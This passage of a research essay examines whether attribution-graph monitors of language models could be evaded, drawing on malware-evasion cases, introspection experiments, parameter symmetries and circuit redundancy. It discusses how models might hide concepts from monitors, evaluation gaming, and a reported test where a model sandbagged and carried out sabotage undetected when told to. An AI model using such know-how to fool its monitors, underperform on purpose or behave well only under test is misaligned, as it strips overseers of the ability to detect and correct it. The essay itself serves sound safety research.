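But running the same monitor after release would add little evidence. If it still gives each version the same result, it will again miss the one unwanted version that remains, so a clean record would only repeat the earlier result. A monitor that wasn't used in the selection might still detect that version.

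Choosing among versions of a model also passes on much less information about the monitor than a training reward does. A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit of information, so verdicts on a million training answers could contain up to a million bits. Picking one of eight versions contains at most three bits, so ten rounds of picking contain at most 30. This suggests that selection by developers is a much weaker pressure, although weak pressure can be enough if the search starts with good candidates, as it did in the BagAmmo attack on Android classifiers. Unlike the attackers in that case, developers who compare versions are not trying to fool their own monitor.

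Selection can also favour models that recognise tests. Taylor describes evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour. Taylor says this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. A structural monitor would not help if a model behaved well only during tests, because the graphs from those tests would contain no unwanted computation.

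### Prompts chosen by outsiders

An outsider can't change a model's weights or compute its attribution graphs, but can choose its prompts. To search for prompts that pass a monitor, the outsider needs some sign of whether the monitor flagged each one, such as a blocked answer or a suspended account. If alerts go only to the developer's staff, the outsider learns less, but the monitor is also less useful for stopping harm as it happens. Because attribution graphs take so long to make, a developer might use them only to review suspicious cases afterwards, which would give an outsider little to learn from.

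This kind of search is a practical problem for today's safeguards. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes a jailbreak defence that combines activation probes with language-model classifiers, which reduced errors and the computation needed. OpenAI uses its own automated attackers to look for jailbreaks before release, and tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

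The evidence on evading graph-reading jailbreak detectors, such as GraphShield, is much weaker because it comes from prompts aimed at a model's safety training, not at the graph. In malware detection, attackers who saw only verdicts did get past graph classifiers, but they had a more precise tool than a prompt. Changing a few words in a prompt can alter large parts of an attribution graph, but an outsider can't easily predict which parts, and the new wording may stop the model from doing what they wanted.

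### What models can do to their own internal states

To evade a structural monitor by choice, a model would have to know or guess that the monitor existed and what kind of graph would pass. It could learn about published monitors from its training data. But it would not normally see its own graph, because researchers make it with a transcoder outside the model. The model would also need enough control over its internal states to change the graph so that it passed.

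Lindsey tested a simple form of such control in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. He had first found a pattern of activations for each word by comparing the model's activations when asked about that word with its activations when asked about other words. He then measured how closely the model's activations matched that pattern while it wrote the sentence.

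The match was closer when the models had been told to think about the word than when they had been told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word, or threatening a punishment for it, had a similar effect. In the more recent models, the pattern faded by the last layer, so they could represent the word internally without being about to write it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that models can hide a thought. Models told not to think about the word still represented it more strongly than the baseline, perhaps because the instruction mentioned it. Evasion might require a model to suppress a concept, and these models did so only partly. The mechanism may also be simple, perhaps marking whichever concept the prompt makes important. Lindsey describes the models' introspective abilities in general as unreliable and dependent on context.

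Follow-up work supports that caution, though it tested whether models notice their internal states, not whether they can control them. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) repeated another of Lindsey's experiments, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. The small model Llama 3.1 8B named the concept 20% of the time, about as often as the best Claude models had, but its performance collapsed when the researchers asked in slightly different ways.

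A separate group tested control more directly a few months before Lindsey. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) gave models feedback in the prompt about one direction in their activations, then tested whether they could report and shift where their activations fell along it. The models did better with more examples and with directions that had a recognisable meaning or accounted for more of the variation in their activations. The directions they could monitor covered only a small part of their internal activity.

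The models in these experiments changed something fairly close to the strength of a feature for a recognisable concept, and CRV relies heavily on feature strengths. The parts of a graph fingerprint that describe connections, such as density and centrality, have no such simple meaning for a model, and none of the experiments measured whether a model could change them deliberately. A monitor that relied more on connections might therefore be harder for a model to steer, but CRV's tests suggest that connections alone would give it less information.

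The evidence of deliberate evasion is stronger for monitors that read text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected, and could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. These tests show what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

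Copying a sentence while thinking of aquariums is also much easier than hiding a computation whose result the model needs. A model that suppressed the features it uses to plan sabotage might no longer be able to plan it.

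## Where the comparison between programs and neural networks holds and fails

Malware authors could evade graph classifiers partly because they can rewrite a program in endless ways without changing what it does. People can also change a neural network in many ways without changing its output, but the best-understood of these changes would not alter its attribution graph. The biggest difference is that a malware author can edit the program directly and test it repeatedly against a detector, while a model normally cannot edit its own network or test it against a monitor.

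### Changes that leave a network's output the same

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The MLP block has several. In its simplest form, it multiplies its input *u* by a table of weights, applies a function *σ* to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second table:

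m = W<sub>2</sub> σ(W<sub>1</sub> u)

Each number that *σ* produces is the activation of one neuron. Suppose someone puts the neurons in a different order and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. With *P* for the reordering,

(W<sub>2</sub> P<sup>−1</sup>) σ(P W<sub>1</sub> u) = W<sub>2</sub> σ(W<sub>1</sub> u),

so the output is the same. Even 20 neurons have more than two billion billion possible orders.

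Rescaling works for some choices of *σ*, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a neuron's input is 3, its incoming weight 2 and its outgoing weight 5, it contributes 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 to the output. Doubling the incoming weight to 4 and halving the outgoing one to 2.5 still gives 30.

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists further symmetries of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Attention heads can swap places. A head's attention scores depend only on the product of two tables of weights, so a change to one table can cancel a change to the other. The same is true of the two tables the head uses to move information between tokens.

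None of these changes would alter an attribution graph made with the same transcoder. A transcoder works only with the inputs and outputs of each MLP block, which stay the same. The edge weights that Ameisen and colleagues define also depend on the attention patterns and each head's combined effect, which also stay the same. This is a fairly safe inference from the formulas. Similarly, renaming or reordering a program's functions doesn't change the structure of its call graph.

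Rotations are a partial exception. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes them among the changes that can preserve a network's function. If someone rotated the activations passed between layers and adjusted the weights to match, the old transcoder would decode the activations incorrectly. Rotating the transcoder in the same way should restore the original graph, so the computation would not have changed.

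Malware authors evaded graph classifiers by adding functions and calls, not by renaming functions. These additions changed the graph but not the program's behaviour. The closest equivalent in a network would be reaching the same result through different intermediate steps, and the symmetries don't show how easily a network could do that. They also don't account for every equivalent network. *Interfaces and Modules* mentions other equivalent networks that exist only for particular values of the weights, which its software doesn't try to find.

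### Whether a task has only one circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that can do a given task, or nearly do it, without the rest. If each task had exactly one possible circuit, a monitor could look for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly, and on average more than 500 consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps.

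Larger networks also have many circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two people in a sentence receives something, with a penalty for reusing connections. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair. The researchers also prove, under certain assumptions, that such alternatives must exist, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some must give nearly the same result.

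Circuits that look different may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated runs under the same conditions. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers trained small networks to use two different rules, the same tests detected the difference.

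*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) disagrees with this interpretation. It reports that circuits found under different analytic choices were more stable than random ones of the same size, but that their functions agreed barely more than by chance. So it isn't settled whether the many circuits are versions of one mechanism. Makou and colleagues also didn't test circuits made of features, which are what an attribution graph shows.

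The researchers found the 85 XOR circuits by choosing different parts of a finished network to keep. The network itself ran the same way throughout, so the circuits don't show that it can disguise its computation in 85 ways. A fixed tracing method would give one graph for each input. The results suggest that networks contain a lot of redundancy, so training might shift a task from one route to another. That would strengthen the comparison with programs, but it is an inference, because none of these experiments trained a network to change its route.

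### Graphs from rules and graphs from training

Software tools extract a call graph from a program by fixed rules, so the same tool always gives the same graph for the same file. The graph can miss calls that depend on information available only while the program runs. An attribution graph depends on a transcoder, and retraining the transcoder gives a different graph.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second million-feature transcoder on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, from a different random start. About nine in ten features that closely matched a single neuron reappeared, but only about one in a hundred of the other features did. The features that reappeared accounted for 14% of all feature activity, so a graph made with the second transcoder would have mostly different points.

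A developer could avoid this by using the model's own neurons as the points of the graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski built such graphs and found them useful, though the graphs had lower replacement scores than those from one of the two transcoder families they compared. Neurons don't require a second round of training, so in this respect a neuron graph is closer to a call graph. It is still a simplification, because researchers keep only the most active neurons.

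A transcoder can also go out of date, as happened when researchers edited one fact in a model. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied larger changes, using sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. They trained two small models for five rounds, each time on text that the model had written in the previous round, and compared them with copies trained on real text. For the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the original autoencoders became steadily less accurate relative to their accuracy on the copies. Further training restored most of the autoencoders' accuracy, but information that had been concentrated in a few features was now spread over many.

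They explain this with a simplified, linear autoencoder. Let *W* be its table of features and *Q* a rotation that mixes them. The reconstruction depends only on *W* multiplied by its own transpose, and

(WQ)(WQ)<sup>T</sup> = W Q Q<sup>T</sup> W<sup>T</sup> = W W<sup>T</sup>.

The mixed features therefore reconstruct the activations equally well, though each feature now means something different. If transcoders behave similarly, a developer who updates a transcoder may also have to retrain the monitor's classifier on new labelled examples, even if the reconstruction score is good.

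Updating an analysis of a model after further training may be easier than starting again. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* describes adapters that cover only what further training changed. They averaged 0.1 to 10 active features per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. But the test covered only one pair of models, and adapters don't capture changes to attention.

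*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that even with a fixed model, replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes such instability partly to the step that selects which parts to keep, because it turns small differences in score into differences in structure. Pruning an attribution graph includes such a step. *CIRCUS* (2026) partly addresses the problem by repeating the analysis under many settings and recording how often each connection appears. A monitor that did this would need more computation, and the differences between prompts would remain.

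### What no detector can do

Cohen (1987) proves that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus, which he describes as a program that can attach itself to other programs and make them viruses too. The proof also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Suppose a program *D* could always tell. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P* itself and infects other programs only if *D* returns "not a virus". *D* is wrong either way, because *P* infects nothing if *D* returns "virus" and spreads if *D* returns "not a virus".

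Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, is more general. It concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If only some programs have a property of this kind, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof relies on the fact that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a perfect checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever delete a certain file. If we take a program that doesn't touch the file and add an instruction at the end to delete it, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original stops. The checker could therefore also determine whether any such program stops, which is impossible. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review such results and list other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including detecting behaviour that starts only when triggered.

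These proofs rule out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that makes some mistakes, so they don't settle whether a structural monitor can work. A detector that flags every program misses no viruses, and one that flags a few harmless programs may still be very useful.

The proofs also assume that programs can run for any length of time with unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights does a fixed amount of computation for each token. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so in principle someone could run the model on all of them and list what it does. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> prompts of 100 tokens, which is far too many to run. A model that can write and run its own programs is also closer to the case the theorems describe.

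A real computer has finite memory too, so the theorems don't strictly apply to ordinary malware either. The graph classifiers failed because software could search for working programs that the classifiers scored as harmless, not because of the theorems.

Cohen's construction would also be difficult for a model to copy, because his program *P* has to run the detector on itself. CRV takes far more computation than the reasoning step it checks, so a model presumably could not work out the exact verdict while producing that step. A rough guess at the verdict might be enough, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

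### What the developer controls

An AI developer has more control than an analyst who receives a suspicious file and has to deal with whatever its author wrote. The developer trains the model, holds its weights and decides who learns about the monitor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which criticises the field's statistical standards, points out that interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists because they have full access to the system and can intervene on it as they like.

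Companies distribute antivirus software to their customers, so an attacker can install a copy and test files against it in private. The BagAmmo attack needed only 7 to 19 rounds of such testing. To search the same way, a model would have to learn something about the monitor's verdicts and retain it between attempts. Training on those verdicts would meet both conditions, because each verdict would affect the weights used in later attempts.

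After release, the weights are normally fixed, and a model that starts every task afresh can't learn from earlier alarms. But during a long task, a blocked action could reveal that the monitor had flagged something, and the model could try again. It could also keep notes between tasks, or work as an agent on the developer's own systems with access to the monitor or its logs. These are inferences about what a search for ways to evade the monitor would require, not reports of models doing this.

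Work on malware detection suggests that keeping a detector secret helps, but that this protection can fail quickly. PhantomCall rarely evaded SAFE+GNN until researchers adapted the attack to that detector. A developer would therefore have good reason to keep a monitor's alarms secret as well as its design.

Transcoders' features can change when they are retrained, and this instability could even help a developer. If some process had favoured computations that passed the monitor with one transcoder, a graph made with a newly trained one might still reveal them. No experiment has tested this, and the benefit would probably be modest. Features that match single neurons tend to reappear in new transcoders, so that part of the graph would change little. The developer would also have to retrain the classifier for each new transcoder, with few labelled cases of sabotage.

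A developer can test a graph by intervening on the model. Malware analysts can also alter a program and run it, so the developer's advantage is one of degree. A developer can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the "signs of deception" still appear, they have nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes one such check, in which a simple classifier could partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of an untrained network.

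Interventions can mislead, though. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other questions made almost no difference. Their activity was nearly the same on every question, so they seem to have supplied a constant signal that the model needed, with no information about any particular city. The zeroing result alone would usually count as good evidence that they help to find the capital.

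Researchers may also make the opposite mistake, concluding that the model wasn't using a feature when in fact another route took over after they switched it off. More varied interventions can help to separate such cases, but each requires more runs of the model, so they are better suited to investigating a suspicious case than to checking every prompt.

### What a disguise would cost

Malware authors often needed little effort to evade a graph classifier, because small additions could be enough and most of the original code stayed the same. Changing its computation might be harder for a model. If later steps need an intermediate result, the model has to compute it somewhere and pass it on, and training against a monitor could damage the ability that the unwanted behaviour requires.

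Some tasks seem to depend on a small set of components. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that switching off features matching a few neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is strong evidence that the trained model relies on those features, but it doesn't show that a model trained differently would have to do addition the same way.

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers looked for alternative circuits. Even their 20 least similar circuits had 11 connections in common, and these alone achieved more than 90% accuracy. They then reduced the 11 to three. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52%, and a search that could not use any of the three found no circuit with an accuracy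 above 80%.

Chen and colleagues still conclude that no connection is indispensable, because the search found accurate circuits without the three connections when it treated the task's two sentence patterns separately. Either way, the circuits shared only 11 connections, about 1% of the more than 900 they had on average. A classifier that summarised a circuit by its density or size would give very little weight to the part that had to stay. The malware classifiers had a similar weakness, since the code that did the damage was still in the graph but no longer determined the score.

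How much room a model has for alternatives may depend on how much of its capacity its tasks use. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A large language model has far more neurons and also learns far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be stronger.

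The number of substitutes a computation has may also depend on how confident the model is. In a second experiment, Yavuz changed the answers of three small models by altering groups of 12 neurons, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This was true in only 4 of the 13 cases where the model had been more sure. Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more sure after looking at some of the results, so this is only a hint that the computations behind confident answers have fewer substitutes.

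A monitor needs a structure that the unwanted computation can't do without and that harmless computations lack. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) suggests that such structures are hard to find. Circuits made of large components, such as attention heads, were consistent from one example of a task to the next, but circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from example to example. Circuits made of features in Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern as the neuron circuits. The features in an attribution graph may therefore be specific to a computation without being necessary for it.

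The concealment features in Qwen3-4B come closest to having both properties. The model could not keep its code word secret without them, but it had been under no pressure to keep the secret in another way. None of these experiments measured how much a disguise reduces a model's performance, which would require comparing how well the model does an unwanted task before and after such pressure.
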